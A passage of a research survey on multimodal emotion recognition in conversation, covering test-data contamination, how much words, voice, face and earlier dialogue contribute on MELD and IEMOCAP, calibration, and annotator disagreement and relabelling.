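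Test material can also reach a system through other datasets. When Wu and colleagues assembled the training data for UEmo-D1, they removed examples in the speech dataset LISTEN that came from MELD's test dialogues. A model trained on all of LISTEN could have been trained on those dialogues and still be described as zero-shot on MELD. PRC-Emo's collection of examples includes EmoryNLP's training lines. Because EmoryNLP shares dialogues with MELD, the search could return the line the system is meant to label, together with its EmoryNLP label. Li and colleagues mention no check for this in describing the collection, but the effect is probably small, since removing the examples lowers the score by only 0.2 points.

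Nobody seems to have directly tested whether models have memorized MELD. One test would be to change the characters' names and reword the lines without changing their emotional content, then see whether scores fall. Another would be to have MELD's annotators label new sitcom scenes that no model could have seen.

### Results on other material

Tu, Jing and colleagues (2026) reassessed existing systems, including on unfamiliar scenarios, in *Is multimodal conversational emotion recognition satisfactory?* They argue that datasets with a fixed set of speakers and topics make it hard for systems to generalize, and that overconfident predictions make them less reliable.

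Wu and colleagues' experiments with UEmo-D1 show how much depends on familiar data. UEmo-D1 is a version of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B that they trained on nearly a million examples from six kinds of emotion task, such as recognizing faces, acted voices and sarcasm. They also trained versions that left out one kind of task:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the ten conversational tests |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.7% |
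| The five other kinds of task | 67.5% |
| Conversational data only | 77.0% |
| All six kinds of task | 77.6% |

Training on the other five kinds of task raised accuracy by 2.8 points, and adding the training portions of the conversational datasets raised it by another 10.1 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the same datasets as the test, with the same labels and annotators. Training only on conversational data also lowered accuracy on the voice-only tests, from 47.0% for the original model to 37.4%.

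Some specialized models' scores depend on how the task is worded. When Wu and colleagues varied the instructions and shuffled the order of the answers, Nano-EmoX, an earlier emotion model with strong reported results, averaged only 16.4% on the conversational tests answering in its usual way. Its average rose to 54.6% when they instead took the permitted answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, so much of its failure was in producing a usable answer.

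The ranking of systems also changes between datasets. Udayagiri and colleagues' classifier scored seven points lower than GPT-4o-mini on MELD but six points higher on IEMOCAP.

### How far to trust a system's confidence

A system that gives each label a probability can warn its user when it is unsure, provided that the probabilities are accurate. If it is 80% confident on each of 100 lines, about 80 of its answers should match the gold labels. Researchers check this with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

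$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a system is 90% confident in half its answers and gets 70% of those right, and is 60% confident in the other half and gets 60% of those right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0, or 10 points.

On the ten conversational tests, Wu and colleagues found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.4 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 21.3 for the newer Qwen3-Omni, even though Qwen3-Omni was slightly more accurate. UEmo-D1 had an ECE of 4.1, but its advantage depended on stopping training early. Two extra passes through the training data raised its ECE across all six kinds of task from 4.7 to 14.2, while accuracy fell by only one point.

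Udayagiri and colleagues use a trained classifier, which tends to be slightly underconfident, to label the lines where its confidence is above a threshold, and pass the rest to GPT-4o-mini. On MELD, 41% of the lines went to GPT-4o-mini, and the combination scored 64.3, compared with 63.1 for GPT-4o-mini alone. The combination also cut the estimated cost of processing a million utterances from $99 to $61. But the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best result on the test data, so part of the 1.2-point gain may not carry over to new conversations.

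## What words, voice, face and earlier dialogue contribute

Many systems that score about 70 on MELD receive each clip's sound and picture as well as its transcript. The score alone does not show which of these inputs a system uses. Researchers test this by removing one input or replacing it with the same type of input from another scene.

### Removal and replacement

Removing a channel measures how much it adds to the others. If a system gets 62% of the lines right from the transcript and 63% from the transcript and audio together, the audio adds one percentage point. That gain depends on what the other channels already convey. An angry voice adds little to a line whose words are plainly angry, even though it would be very informative by itself.

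Replacing one channel with the same channel from another clip measures how strongly a system's answers depend on it. For example, the tester might keep the transcript of one of Chandler's lines but supply the audio of one of Phoebe's from another episode. If the answers stay the same, the system was ignoring the audio. If many of them change, the audio influences the answers, whether or not the correct audio was helping. *Perceptual Score* (2021) generalized this test by measuring how much accuracy a model loses when the tester swaps one channel among the test examples.

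A randomly swapped input can still fit the right answer. *SHAPE* (2022) separates swaps between examples with the same label from swaps between examples with different labels, because the two can have opposite effects that cancel out when averaged. This matters on MELD, where two randomly chosen test lines share a gold label about 29% of the time, usually neutral.

### Trained systems

In the first experiments on MELD, Poria and colleagues used text and audio but no video. DialogueRNN had a weighted F1 of 57.0 with text, 41.8 with audio and 60.3 with both. The audio input was a large set of measurements of the voice, such as its pitch, so it contained little of what the characters said. With audio alone, the system recognized anger nearly as well as with text (35.2, against 40.6) but recognized joy very poorly (13.2, against 50.3). Combining the two helped most with sadness, which scored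 24.2 with text, 14.0 with audio and 34.6 with both.

Text is still far ahead of voice and face in newer systems, including three in the table below. *Emotion Recognition in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (2025) and *MVFA* (2026) report results on the standard MELD test set. Wang and Beigi used their filtered version of MELD, so their scores are not directly comparable with the others.

| System | Text | Audio | Video | Audio and video | All channels used |
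|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialogueRNN | 57.0 | 41.8 | – | – | 60.3 |
| *Emotion Recognition in Multi-Speaker Conversations* | 66.1 | 47.3 | 37.8 | – | 67.8 |
| *MVFA* | – | – | – | 35.4 | 66.0 |
| Wang and Beigi | 57.9 | – | 41.8 | 48.2 | 64.3 |

Without text, MVFA's weighted F1 is only four points above the score for always answering neutral, and its accuracy of 47.2% is slightly below.

The clips may contain more emotional information than this result suggests. Wang and Beigi got 48.2 from the same two channels, so a lot depends on how a system processes sound and images and on whether the clips match the lines. They also gained 6.4 points from combining all three channels, compared with 1.7 in *Emotion Recognition in Multi-Speaker Conversations*. Cleaner clips may be one reason. Another is that their text classifier was weak, which left more errors for the other channels to correct.

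Audio tends to help more on IEMOCAP than on MELD. When Zhu and colleagues removed the separate sound vector from CLEAR, macro F1 on IEMOCAP fell by 3.5 points. On MELD, removing the separate vector for the line's words lowered the score by only 1.2 points, which was still slightly more than removing the sound vector did.

### A text model against speech models

In *From Generative to Discriminative*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) compared general-purpose models without fine-tuning them on either dataset. Gemma3-27b, a Google language model, received only the transcript, and several other models received only the speech. The IEMOCAP results are for the four-label version.

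| Model | Input | MELD accuracy | MELD macro F1 | IEMOCAP macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27b | Transcript | 57.3 | 47.3 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Speech | 53.6 | 43.3 | 67.5 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Speech | 58.6 | 40.0 | 76.7 |

Watawana and colleagues found that Gemma had a higher macro F1 on MELD than every speech model they tested, including specialized ones they trained on the dataset. On IEMOCAP, Gemma's macro F1 was 22 points below the best speech model's. They conclude that the emotional signal in MELD is largely in the words. Their accuracy results support this less clearly, since Audio Flamingo 3 scored slightly higher than Gemma.

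The comparison also did not separate words from tone, because a recording of speech contains the words too, and a good speech model can recognize them. Gemma received a correct transcript, while the speech models received MELD's badly cut clips. When Watawana and colleagues transcribed the clips with the speech recognizer Whisper, the word error rate was 32% on MELD and 8% on IEMOCAP. Some MELD clips were so short that Whisper detected no words.

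Transcript errors lowered one trained model's score on MELD. Its macro F1 was 32.1 from speech alone, 37.8 with Whisper's transcript added and 46.0 with the correct transcript. A live assistant would also have to make its own transcript, though it would not normally have to work from clips that cut off the speaker.

*OmniVox* avoids one weakness of this comparison by giving the same model different inputs. With three earlier turns as context, Gemini 2.0 Flash had these weighted F1 scores:

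| Dataset | Transcript | Audio | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELD | 62.8 | 48.9 | 61.7 |
| IEMOCAP | 44.2 | 49.9 | 46.3 |

The datasets still differ. On IEMOCAP, adding a transcript to the audio even lowered the score, although the transcript contained only information already in the recording. Perhaps the model gave written words too much weight.

### Seven versions of the same input

Kim and colleagues (November 2026) both removed and replaced the target line's audio and video in one experiment. They tested three omni models from 2025, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 and MiniCPM-o 2.6, on MELD's 2,610 test utterances and 7,380 utterances from IEMOCAP with six labels. The models always received the correct transcript and up to ten earlier lines as text.

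Kim and colleagues took the unrelated audio and video from another dialogue in the same dataset. On IEMOCAP, that dialogue also came from the same recording session. They chose the replacements at random without looking at their labels. When they replaced both channels, they used a single clip, so the voice and picture matched each other but not the transcript. They repeated the replacements with three different random pairings.

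Qwen's accuracy on MELD in the seven conditions was as follows:

| Added to the transcript and earlier lines | Accuracy | Difference from text only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.9 | – |
| Correct audio | 63.2 | +1.3 |
| Correct video | 61.0 | −0.9 |
| Correct audio and video | 62.8 | +1.0 |
| Unrelated audio, correct video | 59.0 | −2.9 |
| Correct audio, unrelated video | 62.3 | +0.5 |
| Unrelated audio and video | 58.2 | −3.7 |

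Adding audio and video to the text raised Qwen's score by only one point but changed many of its answers. With both channels, Qwen corrected 194 of its text-only errors and got 168 previously correct answers wrong. The net gain was 26 lines out of 2,605, small enough to be chance. A removal test measures only this net gain, so it would suggest that Qwen makes little use of audio and video.

The correct clip therefore changed many of Qwen's answers, but it led to a wrong answer almost as often as to a right one. When Kim and colleagues substituted an unrelated clip, about 490 answers changed and accuracy fell by nearly five points. A channel can thus add little net benefit, because its good changes barely outnumber its bad ones, and still do harm when it is misleading, because it can change many answers.

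Qwen was sensitive mostly to audio. It scored two points lower with the correct video and unrelated audio than with the correct video alone, a statistically significant drop. Neither replacing only the video nor including the correct video made much difference.

The results for all three models are similar in some respects:

| Dataset and model | Text | Text and audio | Text and video | Text, audio and video | Text with unrelated audio and video |
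|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELD, Qwen | 61.9 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 62.8 | 58.2 |
| MELD, Baichuan | 36.6 | 40.7 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 33.0 |
| MELD, MiniCPM | 43.1 | 43.4 | 41.9 | 44.5 | 41.6 |
| IEMOCAP, Qwen | 49.8 | 51.4 | 48.2 | 50.4 | 45.4 |
| IEMOCAP, Baichuan | 46.3 | 50.5 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 43.0 |
| IEMOCAP, MiniCPM | 45.1 | 48.6 | 46.0 | 47.8 | 46.0 |

Correct audio raised accuracy in all six pairings of model and dataset. The gains were statistically significant for all three models on IEMOCAP, but only for Baichuan on MELD. Video raised accuracy over text in only two pairings, neither significantly, and it significantly lowered Qwen's accuracy on IEMOCAP. In five of the six pairings, accuracy was higher with text and audio than with text, audio and video. MELD's misaligned clips and crowded shots may explain some of video's poor results, but IEMOCAP has neither problem to the same degree.

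Accuracy was lower with unrelated audio and video than with the correct clip in all 18 comparisons (three models, two datasets and three random pairings). The losses ranged from 1.2 to 6.2 points, and all were significant.

### Worse than nothing, or only worse than the right clip

A model may do worse with a wrong clip than with the correct one because it lacks useful information or because the wrong clip leads it to a wrong answer. To separate these causes, Kim and colleagues also compared each replacement with leaving the channel out. The replacement did significantly worse in 32 of 54 comparisons, so wrong audio or video was often worse than none.

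Seven comparisons showed a significant gain, which is odd because audio from another scene carries no information about the speaker's emotion. On MELD, for example, MiniCPM scored one to two points higher with the correct video and unrelated audio than with the correct video alone, in all three random pairings. The number of video frames MiniCPM takes in depends on the length of the audio, so adding audio may have changed what it received from the video. It may also work better with the kind of input it was mostly trained on.

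Whatever the cause, it suggests that removal tests can mislead. Adding a channel such as the voice can improve a model even if the model gets no emotional information from it. A tester who only removes channels would wrongly attribute the improvement to emotional information in the voice.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the emotion in the unrelated audio mattered. After they adjusted for differences in the mix of emotions, Qwen's accuracy on MELD was 7.6 points lower when the audio came from a line with a different gold label than when it came from a line with the same label. The emotional content of the wrong audio therefore seems to have affected the model's answers, beyond any general disruption from the mismatch.

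It isn't clear whether that content was in the tone or the words. Unrelated audio contains a different sentence, so Qwen may have based its answer partly on that sentence rather than only on the transcript. To isolate tone, a tester would need recordings of the same line spoken in different ways.

In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues looked at 106 MELD lines that Qwen labelled correctly with their own audio but wrongly with unrelated audio. They blocked the model's internal connections from the audio to the point where it produces the label, in one group of its 28 layers at a time. As a control, they blocked the same number of connections from the video. Blocking the audio in the first nine layers had almost no effect. Blocking it in the last nine raised the odds of the correct label against its strongest rival by about 19% more than the control did, and recovered about 9% of the answers.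 The misleading audio therefore has some of its effect late in processing, but most of the errors remained after blocking.

These are small open models, and even with the correct clip, two of the three scored lower on MELD than they would have by always answering "neutral". Stronger models may combine the channels better, and the method would work just as well on them.

### When words and tone disagree

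Unrelated audio is an artificial problem, but people do say "Great" in a flat voice. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, measured how often ordinary speech contains such conflicts and whether they cause errors. They scored each utterance in four steps:

1. A published word list gives a valence, arousal and dominance value for each word. The average over the line's words is the text's position on the three scales.
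2. A speech model estimates the same three values from the recording.
3. The distance $d$ between the two positions measures how far words and voice disagree. If the words are at (0.6, 0.2, 0.1) and the voice at (−0.2, 0.4, 0.1), the distance is $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.2^2 + 0^2} \approx 0.82$.
4. A statistical model describes the distances in the training data as a mixture of two bell curves, one centred on small distances and one on large. The incongruence score is the probability that an utterance belongs to the second:

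$$p = \frac{w_2 f_2(d)}{w_1 f_1(d) + w_2 f_2(d)}$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the shares of utterances in the two groups, and $f_1(d)$ and $f_2(d)$ are the heights of their bell curves at distance $d$. On a sample of 120 MELD utterances, the score correlated at 0.58 with human judgments of whether words and voice conflicted. The two raters agreed only moderately with each other.

Jing and Laban then tested OpenAI's GPT-audio on MELD, CMU-MOSEI and eNTERFACE'05, a collection of acted sentences. When the model received text and audio, it made more errors on examples with higher incongruence scores in all three datasets. On MELD, the odds of an error rose by 15% for each standard deviation increase in the score, which is equivalent to an error rate rising from 42% to about 45%.

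The MELD result is fragile. With text alone, the odds rose by 11%, and the difference between the two conditions was not significant. The effect may therefore come partly from lines whose words are hard to interpret anyway. When Jing and Laban replaced the speech model that estimates the voice's position, the effect disappeared. Two other audio models showed increases of 14% and 7%, neither significant.

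On MELD, the effect also varied by emotion, with incongruence linked to more errors on neutral lines and fewer on angry ones. This may be because an angry voice is easy to recognize whatever the words are, while a lively delivery can lead the model to label a neutral line as emotional.

Classifiers trained on the acted sentences showed the opposite pattern, doing better on incongruent utterances than on congruent ones. Jing and Laban gave them only six numbers for each utterance, three for the words and three for the voice, and the classifiers were right 85% to 96% of the time. A trained classifier can use a mismatch as a clue. For example, if actors usually deliver the fear sentences with a particular gap between words and voice, that gap helps to identify fear.

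Jing and Laban take this as a sign that the language models' difficulty lies in combining the two channels, not in the signal. They add that the classifiers had training and the language models did not, which could also explain the difference. The sentences in eNTERFACE also come from a small fixed set, each written for one emotion, so a trained classifier might recognize a sentence from its three word values and hardly need the voice.

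Adding audio to the transcript lowered GPT-audio's accuracy on MELD from 59.7% to 58.0% with a simple prompt, and from 60.6% to 54.0% with a prompt that included rules for resolving conflicts. On the acted sentences, audio raised accuracy with both prompts, by nine points in one case, so the model can evidently use a speaker's voice when it expresses emotion clearly.

These results leave out about a fifth of MELD's test lines because none of their words were on the word list. Most were very short, such as "Okay." or "What?", averaging 2.4 words. Tone should matter most in these lines, so the study provides little evidence about the part of MELD where audio is most likely to help.

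### Earlier dialogue

Earlier lines should help a lot with short replies such as "Yeah", and on IEMOCAP they do. Jeong and Nyamathi trained text classifiers with different numbers of earlier turns and found that ten turns raised weighted F1 from 64.9 to 79.4 with four labels, and from 52.4 to 62.8 with six. Sadness gained most, at 22 points, and anger least, at about 8. They suggest that angry lines often contain accusations or swearing, whereas a sad speaker may say only "I guess".

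Earlier dialogue did not improve the same method's overall score on MELD, where weighted F1 was 59.2 without context and 59.1 with ten earlier turns. Recognition of anger improved by 2.8 points in one version of the classifier, but joy, surprise and neutral showed no reliable change.

Peuvot, Besançon and colleagues (2026), in *Enriching Speech Emotion Representations with Conversational Context*, found the same contrast using only sound. Their system averages the features of the preceding audio and adds the result to those of the target line. On four-label IEMOCAP, 25 seconds of context raised balanced accuracy from 68.4% to 79.1%. On MELD, the best result with context was 28.0%, compared with 27.6% without it.

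When the context was replaced with audio from another conversation between the same two actors, balanced accuracy on IEMOCAP was only 69.8%, so the gain from context did not come from more exposure to the actors' voices. With the right utterances in shuffled order, accuracy was 75.9%, which preserved about 70% of the gain.

The persistence of emotions across utterances may explain much of the gain that systems get from earlier dialogue on IEMOCAP. In the data that Peuvot and colleagues used, the same emotion continues for an average of 7.4 utterances in a row, or 34 seconds, so a system can do well by assuming that the current utterance has the same emotion as the last few. On MELD, an emotion lasts an average of 1.7 utterances, or 5.5 seconds, and that assumption often fails. A large gain from context on IEMOCAP is therefore weak evidence that a system follows how one person's remark affects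 another.

Results for general-purpose models on MELD are mixed:

- In *How to Retrieve Examples in In-context Learning to Improve Conversational Emotion Recognition* (2025), a language model's macro F1 fell from 0.58 to about 0.50 as the context grew from zero to ten turns. On IEMOCAP it rose from 0.47 to 0.57.
- In *OmniVox*, three earlier turns raised Gemini's text score by 1.6 points but lowered GPT-4o-Audio's score from sound alone by 3.6.
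- Jing and Laban gave GPT-audio the preceding turns for 704 MELD utterances, chosen so that the seven emotions were about equally common. Accuracy rose from 54.8% to 57.5% with text and from 52.3% to 56.5% with text and audio, a gain of three to four points.

The last result may be higher because the sample had fewer neutral lines than ordinary MELD, which has many. When a neutral line follows an argument, the context can lead a model to label it anger. Differences in the models and prompts could also explain the higher result.

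Context can help with some lines even when its average gain is near zero. *DiaRelay* (2026), which describes a system that carries a compact memory of the dialogue forward, gives two MELD examples in which the useful clue came much earlier. For a line labeled fear, the clue is Chandler's "You kissed my best Ross!", six utterances before. For a line labeled sadness, it is Joey's "That part was perfect for me!", twelve utterances before. Versions of the system without the memory got both lines wrong. These are selected successes, so they don't show how common such lines are.

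### How much of MELD is reading

A high score on MELD is mainly evidence that a system can infer emotion from written sitcom dialogue. PRC-Emo, which uses only text, scores 70.4, and CLEAR, which also uses the voice and face, scores 70.1. In most of the experiments above, audio and video together add between zero and three points to a good text system. Scriptwriters put much of the emotion into the words, and the transcript is cleaner than the clips.

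MELD still tests more than reading. Correct audio helped all three of Kim and colleagues' models, though only slightly in two cases, and the annotators watched the clips. Some of their labels make little sense without the clips. In one example from Poria and colleagues, a character says, "Great, now he is waving back." The words suggest joy, but the speaker has a flat tone and a frown, and the gold label is disgust. Another such line is "This guy fell asleep!", which people who only read it disagreed about.

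It is uncertain how many lines like this MELD contains. Jing and Laban report that in 23.9% of the incongruent utterances, the voice indicates the right emotion while the transcript is misleading, compared with about 3% in the acted sentences. They give "Oh, that's so Monica" as a line that could be warm or sarcastic. But the figure probably depends on their word list, which gives the right label for only 19% of MELD lines when used alone. GPT-audio gets about 60% right from the transcript, so a capable language model would need the voice less often than 23.9% suggests.

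CH-SIMS, a collection of Chinese video clips, has separate labels for the words, voice and face in each clip, as well as for the whole clip, on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). In *Calibrating Multimodal Consensus for Emotion Recognition*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a clip in which someone says, "Zhang Yang, thank you." Annotators rated the words 1.0, the voice 0.2, the face −1.0 and the whole clip −0.6. An earlier system that used all three channels predicted 0.13, which is slightly positive. Zhong and colleagues attribute the error to the system's dependence on text, which they say arose because it used a pretrained language model for the words but much simpler features for sound and images.

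MELD has no such labels, but EmotionLines is a partial substitute. Its annotators, who only read the lines, reached no majority on 2,772 of them. Most of these are probably in MELD, with a label from people who watched the clip. If audio and video improve a system's score much more on these lines than on the rest, the system is probably using the actors' delivery to identify emotions that the script leaves unclear. This difference is hard to see in the overall score, because a majority of annotators agreed on the other four-fifths of the lines from the text alone.

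## How far people agree on the labels

Poria and colleagues released a kappa of 0.43 for MELD, but not the three students' individual votes. The kappa, the label counts and the number of discarded lines are enough to estimate how the votes split. By that estimate, the students were unanimous on only about 39% of the lines, and nearly all the other gold labels were decided by two votes to one.

### From kappa to votes

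The calculation starts with chance agreement, which is the sum of the squared label shares, from 47.0% for neutral down to 2.6% each for disgust and fear:

$$p_e = 0.470^2 + 0.168^2 + 0.119^2 + 0.117^2 + 0.073^2 + 0.026^2 + 0.026^2 \approx 0.28$$

Solving the kappa formula for the observed agreement gives

$$p_o = 0.28 + 0.43 \times (1 - 0.28) \approx 0.59$$

So two of the students, picked at random, gave the same label to about 59% of the lines.

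On a unanimous line every pair of students matches, on a two-to-one line one pair in three does, and on a three-way split none does. Let $u$ be the share of unanimous lines and $s$ the share of two-to-one lines. Poria and colleagues lost at most 89 lines to three-way splits, or 0.6%, so

$$u + s = 0.994 \qquad u + \tfrac{1}{3}s = 0.59$$

which gives $u \approx 0.39$ and $s \approx 0.60$. In the test set, one of the three students rejected the gold label on roughly 1,600 of the 2,610 lines. Even a system that gave the gold label every time would match any one student on only about 80% of them.

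This is an approximation because it uses the shares of the final labels in place of the shares of the students' own votes. The substitution does not affect the result much. The unanimous share would be 36% if the students' votes were more evenly spread than the final labels, with chance agreement of 0.25, and 42% if chance agreement were 0.32.

MELD has surprisingly few three-way splits. *EmoS* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) had three people apply the same seven labels to 4,403 clips from CH-SIMS v2, a newer version of the Chinese collection. They were unanimous on 45% of the clips, split two to one on 46%, and chose three different labels on 8%. MELD's annotators were unanimous less often but almost never chose three different labels. They may have settled some difficult lines by discussion. If MELD had originally had 8% three-way splits, the unanimous share would still be only about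 43%.

### Four new annotators

Ben Khalifa and colleagues tested whether systems' errors on these datasets coincide with disagreement between people. They first ran four language models zero-shot. LLaMA-70B did best on MELD, with a weighted F1 of 62.8 and a macro F1 of 52.0. Its F1 was 72 for neutral but only 40 for disgust and 33 for fear.

Some of the other scores in their table are wrong. Qwen-32B has an F1 of exactly zero for joy on MELD, but 56 for happiness on DailyDialog. It probably answered with a word that the scoring program did not accept, such as "happiness". With a joy score like the other models', its weighted F1 would be about 62 instead of 52.9, nearly level with LLaMA's. The macro F1 scores for Qwen and GPT-OSS on MELD are sums of seven emotion scores that should be divided by seven but were divided by eight. Correcting this raises Qwen's from 36.9 to 42.1 and GPT-OSS's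 from 43.4 to 49.6. LLaMA's MELD scores have neither problem.

Ben Khalifa and colleagues read 300 misclassified lines and noticed that many were very short or contained negations, exclamations or interjections. They then automatically tagged the full test sets for these features. On DailyDialog, all four models misclassified 45% to 50% of the lines with negations or exclamation marks, while short replies caused fewer errors. They take the shared pattern as a sign that the benchmarks are at fault, but the models could share it even if every label were correct, because exclamation marks are more common in emotional lines and all four models were better at neutral ones.

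Four people each relabelled 200 utterances from each of four datasets, and the original gold label counted as a fifth annotator's answer. Average pairwise kappa was 0.43 for MELD (where the annotators had more than the text), 0.29 for DailyDialog, 0.27 for IEMOCAP and 0.14 for EmoryNLP.

At least four of the five labels matched in only 35% of cases, and most of those cases were neutral. Fear, disgust and sadness mostly had the support of three annotators or fewer. High agreement on MELD may therefore largely show that people can recognize when little emotion is expressed.

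These results need some caution because, with 200 utterances, the margin of error on a share of 35% is about 7 points. Ben Khalifa and colleagues also made sure the samples contained every emotion, which may have given rare, disputed emotions more weight than they have in the full datasets. Two of the kappas, 0.43 for MELD and 0.14 for EmoryNLP, are the same as those in the datasets' original papers. That could be a coincidence, but sampling error alone would usually shift a kappa from 200 utterances by a few hundredths, so the MELD figure is weak evidence that new annotators would reproduce the original level of agreement.

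Ben Khalifa and colleagues also looked for the causes of disagreement. They marked 100 lines per dataset for features such as whether the speaker's intention and the context were clear, and whether the line contained an emotion word. On EmoryNLP, lines with only two or three matching labels tended to have an unclear intention, several intentions at once, or no emotion word. A simple classifier used these features to predict whether agreement on a line would be low, medium or high, and was right 84% of the time on MELD. It was apparently tested on only about 25 lines, so the true figure could easily be 70%. The result still suggests that disagreement is not just carelessness, because careless mistakes would not depend much on what a line says.

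### Replacing MELD's labels

Guo and colleagues also revised some of MELD's labels. They removed clips shorter than a second and clips in which laughter or camera cuts hid the speaker, and kept 5,000. For each clip, three people chose one or more labels from a list of 27 emotions and neutral. The researchers used these answers to check the original labels and changed 1,031 (24%). The new labels are not much more certain than the old ones. The estimated confidence was 0.7 or higher for fewer than half of the clips.

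A language model changed nearly twice that share. For *MELT* (2025), researchers removed lines with very short clips or vaguely named speakers, which left about 70% of MELD's lines. They gave GPT-4o each remaining line with the speaker's name and the season and episode numbers, but without the clip or the neighbouring lines, so it had to rely on the words and on whatever it had learned about *Friends* in training. They asked it to describe how the voice might sound and to choose one of MELD's seven emotions. Its label differed from MELD's on 46.4% of the training lines and 47.5% of the test lines.

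| Emotion | MELD's labels (test lines kept) | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 827 | 660 |
| Joy | 262 | 389 |
| Surprise | 167 | 304 |
| Anger | 270 | 127 |
| Disgust | 59 | 124 |
| Fear | 42 | 103 |
| Sadness | 170 | 90 |

Nearly half of the labels changed, and two of MELD's student annotators differed on almost as many lines, about 41%. Kappa between GPT-4o and the gold labels on the test lines comes to about 0.38, not far below the 0.43 among the students.

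Twenty people then watched clips and chose between the two labels without knowing which was which. Overall they preferred GPT-4o's, by more than 70% for anger and surprise, but they preferred MELD's for fear and sadness. GPT-4o had changed many of the fear and sadness lines to neutral, and the researchers note that these clips were often subdued. A model that never heard the voice would probably miss such subdued emotion.

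New viewers often found another label more fitting than MELD's, so many of its labels are open to challenge, but the experiment does not show that they were mistakes. The viewers had to pick one of two labels, even if both fitted. If one of the three students had already rejected a label, other viewers would often reject it too. The paper also does not give the number of clips behind the preferences.

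*MELT* also trained four speech models on each set of labels and tested them on four other datasets. Balanced accuracy was higher with GPT-4o's labels in 15 of the 16 comparisons and tied in the other. This evidence has a similar weakness. GPT-4o used neutral less and fear and disgust more, and training on a more even mix of emotions tends to raise balanced accuracy even if the labels are no more accurate.

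People have also preferred a model's labels on texts that don't come from *Friends*. In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's labels with human ones on 990 short texts where the two differed, drawn from tweets, Reddit comments and accounts of emotional experiences. Fifty-nine evaluators, who did not know the source of the labels, consistently preferred GPT-4's. Yet when GPT-4 was scored against the human labels in the usual way, it did no better than small classifiers trained on those labels. A system can therefore lose points for answers that most people would prefer to the gold label.

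In *Fuzzy Fingerprinting Encoder Pre-trained Language Models for Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Pereira, Moniz and Carvalho (2026) asked people to choose between two classifiers. Their method builds a "fingerprint" for each emotion, a ranked list of the positions in the language model's output vector that are most active for that emotion. It labels a new line with the emotion whose fingerprint is most similar. On MELD, it reduced the share of emotional lines mislabelled as neutral from 25% to 22% but raised the share of neutral lines mislabelled as emotional from 19% to 21%. Macro F1 rose only slightly, from 46.9 to 47.1.

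The human assessment used DailyDialog, not MELD. Three experts in computational linguistics judged all 69 test lines on which the fingerprint classifier and a standard one disagreed, and they favoured the fingerprint classifier's label for 59%. With so few lines, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the preference could be due to chance. Agreement among the experts had a kappa of 0.47, even though they chose between only two options for each line.

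Pereira and colleagues also give an example of a doubtful gold label. DailyDialog labels "You still have not given me those files I've asked you for" as neutral, but their classifier predicted anger. They suggest that the label is either a mistake or based on something the annotator knew that isn't in the line.

### Error, ambiguity and differences between annotators

Annotators can split their votes for several reasons, which call for different remedies. One annotator may have made a mistake that should be corrected. The line may be ambiguous, so that careful people reach different answers. Or the annotators may understand the speaker the same way but use the labels differently.

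Some labelling mistakes are easy to spot. Guo and colleagues found duplicate clips in MELD with different labels. Unless the surrounding dialogue differs, at least one label in each pair must be wrong. The team describes these cases as a small fraction of its corrections. *Emotion Recognition in Conversation using Probabilistic Soft Logic* lists DailyDialog lines labelled as having no emotion, including "What a creep!" and "Ah! You're bleeding all over!"

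Other mistakes can be detected only when the writer's own emotion is known, as with the social media posts that their authors labelled. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) analyses 1,001 descriptions of events, each written about a known emotion. With the emotion word removed, annotators chose the wrong one of seven options 27.8% of the time for texts by men and 23.6% for texts by women. Some of these mistakes are reasonable. For example, one writer felt disgust on reading that hunters had killed a famous lion, but without the word "disgust", anger or sadness would be a sensible guess.

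The label in that example is wrong about the writer but reasonable given the text, which shows why ambiguity is hard to separate from error. MELD's discarded lines include "You know? Forget it!", which the three students each labelled differently, as sadness, disgust and anger. Someone who gives up on a conversation could plausibly feel all three. In other cases the ambiguity comes from missing information, as it did for the people who had only the text of "This guy fell asleep!"

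*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) shows how much a single-label rule can exaggerate disagreement. It analyses labels for 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, where annotators could choose up to three emotions. The two most active annotators listed the same emotion first for 42% of the passages but had at least one emotion in common for 62%. When one chose anger, the other included disgust 2.4 times as often as usual. If each could choose only one emotion, some of this overlap would look like disagreement.

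A third annotator labelled only 184 of the passages. This annotator's agreement with the other two seemed close to zero across the whole book, but it was about five times as high on those 184 passages. Most of the apparent disagreement came from missing labels, although the passages this annotator chose to label may also have been easier.

Researchers can see differences between annotators only if they record who gave each label. When Guo and colleagues had the first 3,000 clips relabelled, one annotator mostly chose neutral, while another chose it for only about a quarter of the clips and often chose surprise or confusion. If two such annotators disagree about one of Chandler's dry remarks, both may have noticed that he is slightly irritated, but one may need to see more irritation before choosing an emotion rather than neutral.

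Öhman and colleagues found similar habits in GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions and neutral. Some annotators consistently chose more emotions per comment than others who had labelled the same comments. Even allowing for that, annotators differed in which pairs of emotions they combined. The same person could often combine anger and annoyance, for example, but keep fear and nervousness apart.

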